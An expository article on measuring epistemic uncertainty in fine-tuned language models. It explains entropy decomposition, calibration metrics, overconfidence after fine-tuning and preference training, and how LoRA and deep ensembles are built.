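# Do ensembles and Bayesian approximations give reliable estimates of epistemic uncertainty in fine-tuned language models?

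## What epistemic uncertainty is and how an estimate of it can be judged

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and no model could remove it. The distinction matters for fine-tuned language models, which are pretrained models trained further on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour, because they are often confident when they are wrong. Ensembles and Bayesian approximations are two families of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, and the estimate is based on how much their predictions differ. A Bayesian approximation replaces the single set of fine-tuned weights with a probability distribution over weights.

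Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model on yes/no questions about chest scans. When asked whether a scan shows fluid around the lung, the model gives "yes" a probability of 95%, but the right answer is "no". Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) start from the same figure in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, where they write that a model 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance that people may never question.

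A lower number, say 60%, might have led a doctor to look at the image, but she still wouldn't have known what to do next. If the image is so blurred that experts would disagree about it, she should order another scan. If it is clear but of a kind almost absent from the fine-tuning data, a radiologist can answer at a glance, and a few hundred more labelled examples might fix the model. A more useful warning is a second number next to the 95%, one that rises only when the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge.

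One wrong answer given with 95% confidence is only weak evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable, because answers that deserve 95% confidence are still wrong about one time in twenty. Judging the estimates requires testing the model on many questions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili will put 50% on each answer, just as for the coin. A dictionary removes the uncertainty about the word, but nothing comparable exists for the coin. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can have a best guess of 20% based on hardly any data. The 50% is roughly the aleatoric part, and the doubt about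 whether 20% is the right figure is roughly the epistemic part, which a single probability can't express.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends partly on which features the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the model receives one feature of each example but separate cleanly when it receives two, so the extra feature removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. In the hospital case, a blood test might settle what the scan could not. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the chosen features and class of models. A practical solution is to hold the input fixed (this scan, this question) and count uncertainty as epistemic only if more training data or a better model could reduce it. Uncertainty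 that only the blood test could resolve then counts as aleatoric.

### Fine-tuning with a small adapter

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and moves all of them, in repeated gradient steps, towards values that give the target text a higher probability. That is expensive to do once for a large model, and an ensemble needs it several times over. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, cut the cost by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

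$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. The pair $B$ and $A$ is the LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). Training now changes $r(d+k)$ numbers where it used to change $dk$. With the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as an example, a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, the full matrix has 16,777,216 entries and the adapter 65,536, one for every 256. Since $B$ starts at zero, the product $BA$ starts at zero too, and every adapter begins from exactly the pretrained model.

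Adapters make ensembles of large fine-tuned models practical by reducing the storage they need. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take about 354 gigabytes, against some 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapters also help Bayesian methods. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for these methods, that a distribution over all the weights of a modern language model is intractable to approximate, while one over the adapter's weights is manageable.

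### Splitting the uncertainty of an averaged prediction

Ten fine-tuned copies of the hospital's model give ten probabilities of "yes" for the same scan. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) describes the distribution over predictions behind such a set, in which each point is itself a probability distribution over the answers. If the ten numbers are all close to 0.5, the case is like that of the forecaster who is sure of her 50%. If they range from 0.1 to 0.9, their average may still be 0.5, but the training has not determined the chance precisely.

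An ensemble supplies a few points from such a distribution. A Bayesian approximation supplies samples by drawing weights from an approximation to the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. In both cases, the model's prediction is the average across members or samples. Wimmer and colleagues warn that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members, which leaves whole regions of the distribution unsampled and affects the epistemic estimate most.

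The usual way to get numbers out of the distribution goes through entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the possible answers. For a yes/no question with probability $p$ of "yes" it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 bits at certainty and 1 bit at 50%. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

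The left side is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the members' predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder $I$, the mutual information, estimates the epistemic part. $I$ equals the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. It is zero only when all the members agree, so it can be called their "disagreement".

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used this split for Bayesian neural networks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that $I$ is the drop in uncertainty about the label that would come from learning the model's parameters. Researchers call the same quantity BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, when they use it to choose which examples to label next.

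Two members and one yes/no question are enough to see how it behaves. Entropies are in bits.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

With both members at 0.50, total uncertainty is one bit and disagreement is zero, as with the coin. With one at 0.90 and the other at 0.10, the total is the same, but more than half of it is disagreement. The hospital would have wanted to see something like the pair at 0.95 and 0.30, where the second member lowers the average to 62.5% and the disagreement is substantial. In the last row, both members give 95% to the wrong answer. Total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, and disagreement is zero because the formula measures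 differences between members, not whether they are correct. Members that share a pretrained model and a training set can easily share a mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, advise reading any such estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty, which seems the right way to interpret the zero here.

Wimmer and colleagues dispute the interpretation of mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, though not the arithmetic behind it. If every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which is the standard way to represent complete ignorance, the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. If the probability is certain to be either 0 or 1, with even odds between the two, the mutual information is a full bit, even though this state is more informed because it rules out everything in between.

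They also object to the aleatoric term, because the members' mean entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true randomness in the data. For example, a good enough model would have no uncertainty about an exam question with one right answer, so a weaker model's uncertainty about it is epistemic by definition. But if two ensemble members made identical predictions of 0.50, the formula would classify all of that uncertainty as aleatoric.

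### Four tests of reliability

Nobody can observe a real model's true epistemic uncertainty about a real question, so researchers judge estimates indirectly, commonly with four checks. Stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. The estimate should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and it should rise on inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Decisions should also turn out better with the estimate than without it.

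The match with frequencies is called calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_K$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

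$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions at 95% confidence and gets 48 right, and answers 40 questions at 60% confidence and gets 26 right. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.15 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The ECE is an average over many cases, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case.

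The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and averages minus its logarithm:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ its correct answer. A correct answer at 95% costs 0.05. On a yes/no question a wrong answer at 60% costs 0.92 and a wrong answer at 95% costs 3.00, as much as 58 correct ones at the same confidence. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that expected NLL reaches its minimum only when the model reproduces the true distribution of answers for each input. That asks for more than calibration does, and it means that NLL mixes accuracy and confidence in one figure.

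Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct bad calibration. It divides the model's raw output scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities, and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. On a two-option question, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a probability of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81%. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. They also warn that if the held-out set is so small that the model makes no errors on it, the fit drives the temperature towards zero and makes overconfidence worse.

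In a real case similar to the hospital example, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images as well as text, on 1,681 yes/no questions about radiology images from the SLAKE dataset. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.789 to 0.892, but NLL got worse, from 0.778 to 0.980. Assigning 50% to each answer on every question would have given a better NLL of 0.693. The fine-tuned model did worse than this because it gave the correct answer a very low probability on some of the questions it got wrong. Temperature scaling reduced NLL to 0.270 and ECE from 0.100 to 0.032.

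That repair did not estimate epistemic uncertainty. It used one model and the same temperature for every scan, and calibration improved by two thirds. Calibration concerns total uncertainty, so a method can be well calibrated with no information about the epistemic part. For example, someone who knows no Swahili and puts 50% on each option of a thousand two-option questions about the language will be calibrated if the correct answers split evenly between the options.

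The same is true of ensembles, as the first two rows of the table show. Their averaged predictions are identical, so any ECE or NLL computed from the average is too, even though the disagreement is zero in one row and 0.53 bits in the other. When a Bayesian method lowers ECE, this shows that its overall confidence is better adjusted, but not that its disagreement follows missing knowledge. Much of the literature reports only ECE and NLL.

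Researchers usually test whether an estimate ranks errors above correct answers by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and three right ones have 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Five of the six possible pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

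AUROC complements ECE because it depends only on how uncertainty scores rank the answers. On yes/no questions, temperature scaling shrinks every confidence but preserves their order, so ECE can fall by two thirds while the AUROC of the model's confidence stays the same. A high AUROC is still weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, since ambiguous scans also cause errors and total uncertainty will be high for those too. A more informative test is whether disagreement ranks errors better than a single model's confidence, which requires no extra computation.

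Testing on unfamiliar inputs comes closer to isolating missing knowledge, because an input can be clear and still be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. The usual score is again an AUROC, with the unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases. Jiménez and colleagues object that the result depends on the shift the experimenter picks as well as on the quality of the estimate. Fine-tuned models add another complication, because a question can be unlike the fine-tuning data but well covered by pretraining, and then there is no reason to expect higher uncertainty. The result also depends on which quantity a study tracks. When Samplawski and colleagues added noise to the SLAKE images, they plotted the entropy of the predictions, which measures total rather than epistemic uncertainty.

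Some decisions depend more than others on separating epistemic uncertainty from the total. In selective prediction, the model withholds its least certain answers and passes those cases to a person. A doctor should see both ambiguous and unfamiliar scans, so total uncertainty is the better guide, as Jiménez and colleagues note. The separation matters more in active learning, the choice of which examples to label next. Labeling more badly blurred scans teaches the model very little, so choosing examples with an estimate that isolates missing knowledge should let the model reach a given accuracy with fewer labels.

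Jiménez and colleagues warn that a method can do well on a task for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty, so even good results in active learning need careful interpretation. This likely happened in the experiments of Samplawski and colleagues, where ScalaBL, a Bayesian method, did especially well when it chose its own training examples. They suspect that having only a small set of random weights kept it from overfitting the few labels it had, which would have helped whichever examples it picked.

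## What fine-tuning does to a model's confidence

Fine-tuning often makes a language model both more accurate and more overconfident, as it did with the radiology questions. How overconfident the model becomes depends on the training. Repeating a small set of questions with known answers inflates confidence in a different way from training on human preferences or rewards. Nearly all the measurements are of total confidence, so they describe the single model that an ensemble or a Bayesian approximation has to improve on.

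### Confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the pattern widely known by plotting the model's probabilities against its accuracy before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Calibration was clearly worse afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report to support the general rule that pretrained (base) models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training harms their calibration even when accuracy improves.

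Newer open models fit the rule. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six of them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. It compared each base model with its post-trained version, first using the same plain prompt for both and then adding the post-trained version's chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's.

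| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
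| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose by almost five points on average, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training itself, and a little came from the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers the probabilities of all four options, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them with other studies.

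Base models can also be well calibrated when they answer in their own words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones.

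Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration of pretrained models through the pretraining loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence on that group would reduce its loss on new text, and a long pretraining run should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left. They assume that pretraining makes all of these improvements, and support this assumption with weaker proofs and experiments.

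Base models are not always well calibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues had them reason step by step before answering maths problems, the models were poorly calibrated even without fine-tuning. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples, so the models were underconfident. Many fine-tuning projects also start from a post-trained model, which may have already lost most of its calibration.

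### How a small dataset produces overconfidence

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which is the NLL of the training answers. On a two-option question the model gives each option a score. If the correct option's score is higher by $z$, the loss is

$$\ell(z) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-z}\right)$$

The loss keeps falling as $z$ grows and never reaches zero, so once all the training answers are right, the model can still lower it by making every score larger, which changes none of its answers.

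A model with a score gap of 3 on every question, old or new, has a confidence of 95% and a training loss of 0.049. If more training doubles the gap to 6, confidence rises to 99.8% and training loss drops to 0.002. If the model gets 80% of new questions right, its NLL on them rises from 0.65 to 1.20. Even if the extra training also raised accuracy to 85%, NLL would be 0.90, still worse than the original 0.65. At 80% accuracy, the best gap would have been 1.39, with an NLL of 0.50, but the model no longer makes any errors on the training set that would push the gap back down.

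Cross-entropy can calibrate a model in pretraining but make it overconfident in fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning repeats its data. Most pretraining text is new to the model, so overconfident predictions raise the loss. A model shown the same few hundred questions dozens of times soon stops getting that correction. Cross-entropy doesn't inherently push a model towards certainty, though. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026), 12 models were trained with cross-entropy on repeated prompts, with a freshly drawn random answer each time, and moved closer to the requested distribution.

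Samplawski and colleagues benchmarked Bayesian methods and also reported results from before and after fine-tuning with ordinary adapters. They used Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters, choosing a version that accepts images for MathVerse and SymbolicRegressionQA. Every run lasted 5,000 steps of four questions each, so runs on smaller datasets repeated the same questions more times.

| Dataset | Training questions | Passes (approx.) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
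|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small (commonsense) | 640 | 31 | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,119 | 18 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| MathVerse (maths with diagrams) | 1,465 | 14 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |
| Circuit Logic (output of a logic circuit) | 10,000 | 2 | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (formula for a plotted curve) | 10,000 | 2 | 0.673 | 0.966 | 1.918 | 0.092 |

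The mechanism is clearest on Winogrande, where accuracy rose by 25 points but negative log-likelihood (NLL) still got much worse. The model was already overconfident at the start, when its NLL on these two-option questions was 1.656, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by giving each option a 50% probability.

On MathVerse the model learned almost nothing that carried over to new problems, and its NLL almost tripled, to 4.757. Nearly all of that loss must come from the 49% of questions it got wrong, at close to 10 each, which means the model gave the correct option a probability of roughly 1 in 17,000. Guessing evenly among the four options would have given an NLL of 1.386.

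Fine-tuning often makes a model overconfident, but not always. On SymbolicRegressionQA, the fine-tuned model was highly confident and nearly always right, because there was a lot to learn and enough data to learn it from. Results on Circuit Logic also improved sharply. NLL even fell slightly on ARC-Challenge after about 18 passes over a small training set, so a small dataset doesn't always make NLL worse.

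*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) states the usual view that fine-tuned models are most overconfident when data are scarce. A second experiment by Samplawski and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same text model on Winogrande, fits this view. As the training set grew from 160 to 10,234 questions, ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.053 and NLL from 3.03 to 0.36, while accuracy rose from 72% to 86%. But the number of passes over the training data also fell, from 125 to about two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of repetition.

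Inflated confidence also distorts the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two ensemble members give opposite answers, each with 80% confidence. Their disagreement is 0.28 bits. If longer training raises both confidences to 99.8%, the disagreement rises to 0.98 bits and the aleatoric part falls almost to zero. The members' information about the question has not changed, so a high disagreement score can partly reflect how long they were trained.

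### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Preference tuning uses human comparisons between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

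The comparison in the MMLU table can't show which part of post-training worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to identifying it by testing three models from one family: the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example conversations, and that version after DPO. The DPO model was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. The result covers only one family, but it suggests that the change of objective matters more than the conversational data.

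Training that simply maximises reward favours putting all the probability on one answer, even when the model's knowledge doesn't justify that confidence. Suppose its knowledge justifies giving three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, its expected reward is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If it always gives the first answer, its expected reward is 0.60. Cross-entropy, by contrast, would be lowest at 60/30/10. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that reward training can leave a model with much of its probability on a single output.

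Human preferences may also bias a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. In their own experiments, the conversation format also affected confidence. They showed post-trained models the same answer twice, once as the assistant's own reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own, depending on how they asked. Extra knowledge can't explain the difference, because the question and answer were identical. A user can therefore reduce overconfidence somewhat, without retraining, by presenting the model's answer back to it as someone else's.

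Developers train reasoning models mostly with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A wrong guess therefore scores the same as admitting ignorance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes models too confident in wrong answers, and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that calibration worsens with GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type. But in tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, post-trained models that reasoned step by step were overconfident on competition-level maths and underconfident on grade-school problems.

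One remedy is to have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the Brier score for this, the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 100% costs 0.30, so bluffing no longer pays.

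Researchers disagree about whether one objective can train a model for both accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals require conflicting changes to the weights, and their method trains for each separately. It matched GRPO's accuracy and greatly reduced overconfidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization* reports improving both at once in maths models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports improving both, in maths and code, after replacing the written confidence with a separate output that ordinary gradient descent can train. All these methods produce one number for total uncertainty and don't estimate the epistemic part separately.

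### Remedies that act on the training

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tried to restore calibration in four open models after preference tuning. Temperature scaling worked well when they fitted it on the same kind of questions as the test, and lowered a Llama 3.1 model's ECE to 0.022. With a temperature fitted on other data, two of the four models got worse, including the Llama model, whose ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251. This is a serious weakness for a general assistant, which gets questions of every kind.

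They instead alternate between fine-tuning the weights with cross-entropy and adjusting the scaling of the output scores to raise the entropy of predictions on held-out inputs. They trained on general instructions and tested on multiple-choice questions. The Llama model's ECE fell to 0.105, and its accuracy fell by about two points. A Mistral model's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results for both models varied noticeably between runs. The entropy step uses no correct answers. It lowers confidence in general, which helps because these models start out overconfident.

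Label smoothing instead changes the training target, giving the correct option slightly less than 100% and dividing the rest among the others. With a target of 95% on a two-option question, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 2.9 and rises beyond it, so training stops widening the gap at that point. Jin and colleagues found an ECE of 0.05 to 0.06 for three of the four models when the training and test questions were of the same kind. However, the smoothed models lost around 14 points or more on average across five general benchmarks.

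The most direct evidence for small supervised datasets comes from an older paper, *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA-13b, a base model, on about 400 MMLU questions at a time for 20 passes. NLL on new questions rose steeply, and averaging five adapters did not prevent this. They also tested three ways of limiting how much training changes the model.

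- **Weight decay** shrinks the weights a little at every step.
- **Early stopping** ends training after one to three passes, before the scores have grown very large.
- **A penalty for leaving the pretrained model** adds to the loss a multiple of the divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's.

Weight decay prevented the steep rise in NLL, but only at extreme strength. Wang and colleagues used values from 100 to 1,000, while the default is 0.01. At their step size, the default shrinks the weights by about 0.05% in total over the roughly 1,000 steps of an MMLU run, and a value of 1,000 shrinks them by 5% at every step. They applied the decay only to the adapter's matrix $B$, which pulls the product $BA$ towards zero and the model back towards its pretrained state. Decay on $A$ alone left NLL high, and decay on both matrices greatly reduced accuracy. Samplawski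 and colleagues used the default strength in 2026 and saw little change, as expected with such weak decay. On the small Winogrande set, ECE went from 0.227 to 0.222.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all three methods usually improved calibration, but stronger settings often reduced accuracy. The methods probably also depend on the pretrained model being well calibrated, as LLaMA-13b was but Qwen3-8B was not on Winogrande. With a strong penalty or very early stopping, the benefit of averaging several adapters in an ensemble could also disappear, because all the members stayed close to the same pretrained model and made similar predictions.

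## How an ensemble is built from one pretrained model

Disagreement between models is informative only if the models could have turned out differently. Networks trained from scratch can differ because they start from different random weights. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model start from the same weights, so their differences must come from another source, and the methods for producing them vary greatly in the computing resources they need.

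### Deep ensembles

The standard design is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. It takes $M$ networks with the same architecture, gives each its own random starting weights, and trains each separately on the whole dataset in its own shuffled order. The default is five networks. The prediction for an input $x$ is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

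$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x; \theta_m)$$

where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of member $m$.

An older way to make members differ is bagging, which trains each one on $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the $N$ available. A given example has a $(1 - 1/N)^N$ chance of never being drawn, or about 37%, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, and that random starts and shuffling were enough. They reason that bagging suits models whose training always ends at the same solution. A neural network has many local optima, so random starts already lead to different solutions, and leaving out data mostly hurts performance.

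*Deep Ensembles* (2019) supports this explanation by comparing networks' predictions. Networks with different random starts reached separate low-loss solutions, called modes, that made different predictions. Networks taken from a single training run often had very different weights but made similar predictions, so distance between weights is poor evidence that networks' predictions differ.

### What a shared start removes

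*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that, after a certain point early in training, copies of a network that continue with different data orders stay linearly connected. This means the loss remains low everywhere on the straight line between their weights. A pretrained language model is probably well past that point, although fine-tuning on a new task is not quite the same as continuing the original training. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) adds that adapters typically keep a model so close to its pretrained state that its outputs change almost linearly with the adapter's weights. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble thus differ only in what they learned after pretraining.

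The table compares five designs for producing five predictions from a model the size of LLaMA-13b, ordered from the one that needs the most computing resources to the one that needs the least. The storage figures are calculated from those of Wang and colleagues, who give 25 GB for the base model and 30 MB for an adapter.

| Design | Random | Shared | Stored | Run for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
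| Separate pretraining | All starting weights, order of all data | Architecture and datasets | 125 GB | 5 full passes |
| Full fine-tuning of copies | Order of fine-tuning data | Starting weights | 125 GB | 5 full passes |
| LoRA ensemble | Starting values of the adapters, order of fine-tuning data | Frozen base model | 25.15 GB | 5 full passes |
| Several output layers | Order of fine-tuning data, starting values of any new layer | Everything below the output layer | Just over 25 GB | 1 full pass and 5 output layers |
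| Monte Carlo dropout on one adapter | Which units are off in each pass | All weights | 25.03 GB | 5 full passes |

Only pretraining each member separately restores the random initialization. This multiplies the compute needed for pretraining by the number of members, which rules it out for anyone working from a single released model. Fine-tuning full copies of one model avoids the extra pretraining but still requires storing a complete set of weights for each member. Wang and colleagues note that, because of this storage requirement, earlier studies of this design used models no larger than GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

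### LoRA ensembles

Wang and colleagues instead gave each member its own adapter on a common base. Their method has five steps.

1. Load the pretrained weights $W_0$ and freeze them.
2. For each member $m$, attach an adapter to the query and value matrices, two of the matrices that a model uses to relate words to each other. Fill $A_m$ with random numbers and set $B_m$ to zero.
3. Shuffle the fine-tuning data differently for each member.
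4. Train each pair $A_m$, $B_m$ separately with cross-entropy, so that the member's weights become $W_0 + B_m A_m$ (with a fixed scaling constant on the product).
5. To answer a question, run the base model once with each adapter, rescale each member's probabilities so that the answer options add up to 1, and average them.

All the members make identical predictions before training, but the random $A_m$ matters from the first step onwards. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, the chain rule gives a gradient of $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. The gradient for $A$ is zero at the start, so only $B$ moves. After one plain gradient step of size $\eta$, and ignoring the scaling constant, the change to the model is

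$$BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A$$

Full fine-tuning would change the matrix by $-\eta G$, which is the same for every copy that sees the same examples. The factor $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the rows of $A$, which at rank 8 are 8 random directions out of 5,120 in LLaMA-13b. Two such sets of directions barely overlap, so the members' weights start to change in almost unrelated ways, even though all are learning the same answers.

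Adapters save storage and load quickly, in about 0.1 seconds compared with 6 seconds for the base model. But $M$ members still need $M$ forward passes. Each adapter changes the values passed on from the first layer it modifies, so the model has to recompute nearly everything for each member.

Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, built a similar ensemble, mainly for image models, with 16 members that run side by side on one processor. It had 12% more parameters than a single model. Predicting on one image took 14.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.2 for a single model and 83 for 16 full models run one after another. Training took as long as for the full models, at about 1,830 seconds per pass over the data. They timed predictions one image at a time, which leaves much of a processor idle, so a busy server would probably gain less.

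*Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) removes the extra passes by merging several trained adapters into a single matrix. The merged adapter improved accuracy on commonsense questions for two Llama models, but it gives only one prediction, so it can't be used to measure disagreement among the original adapters.

The basic method has changed little. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) trained five adapters of rank 8 on Mistral-7b, each with 3.4 million trainable parameters. They penalized the size of $BA$, which amounts to assuming, before fine-tuning, that the right weights lie near the pretrained ones. This lets them treat the five members as a rough approximation to the posterior. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) still uses five adapters of rank 8, applied to the query and value matrices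 and trained with different random seeds.

### Where the members' differences come from

Wang and colleagues tested the two sources of randomness separately on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They varied either the members' starting adapters or the order of the training data, and kept the other the same. Either source alone made the ensemble beat its members, but data order contributed more. For networks trained from scratch, researchers have usually found that the random starting weights matter most.

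The reversal is plausible, since adapters with different random values still begin as the same model, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one dataset, and Wang and colleagues limit the conclusion to training with regularisation, such as strong weight decay. They also judged diversity by how much averaging improved the results, not by measuring disagreement. They recommend using both sources of diversity.

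Adapters may even produce more varied members than full fine-tuning. Mühlematter and colleagues compared the two on photographs of skin lesions. The main weight changes were nearly unrelated from one adapter to another, while the fully fine-tuned copies stayed close to the pretrained weights and to each other. The adapter members also predicted different labels more often.

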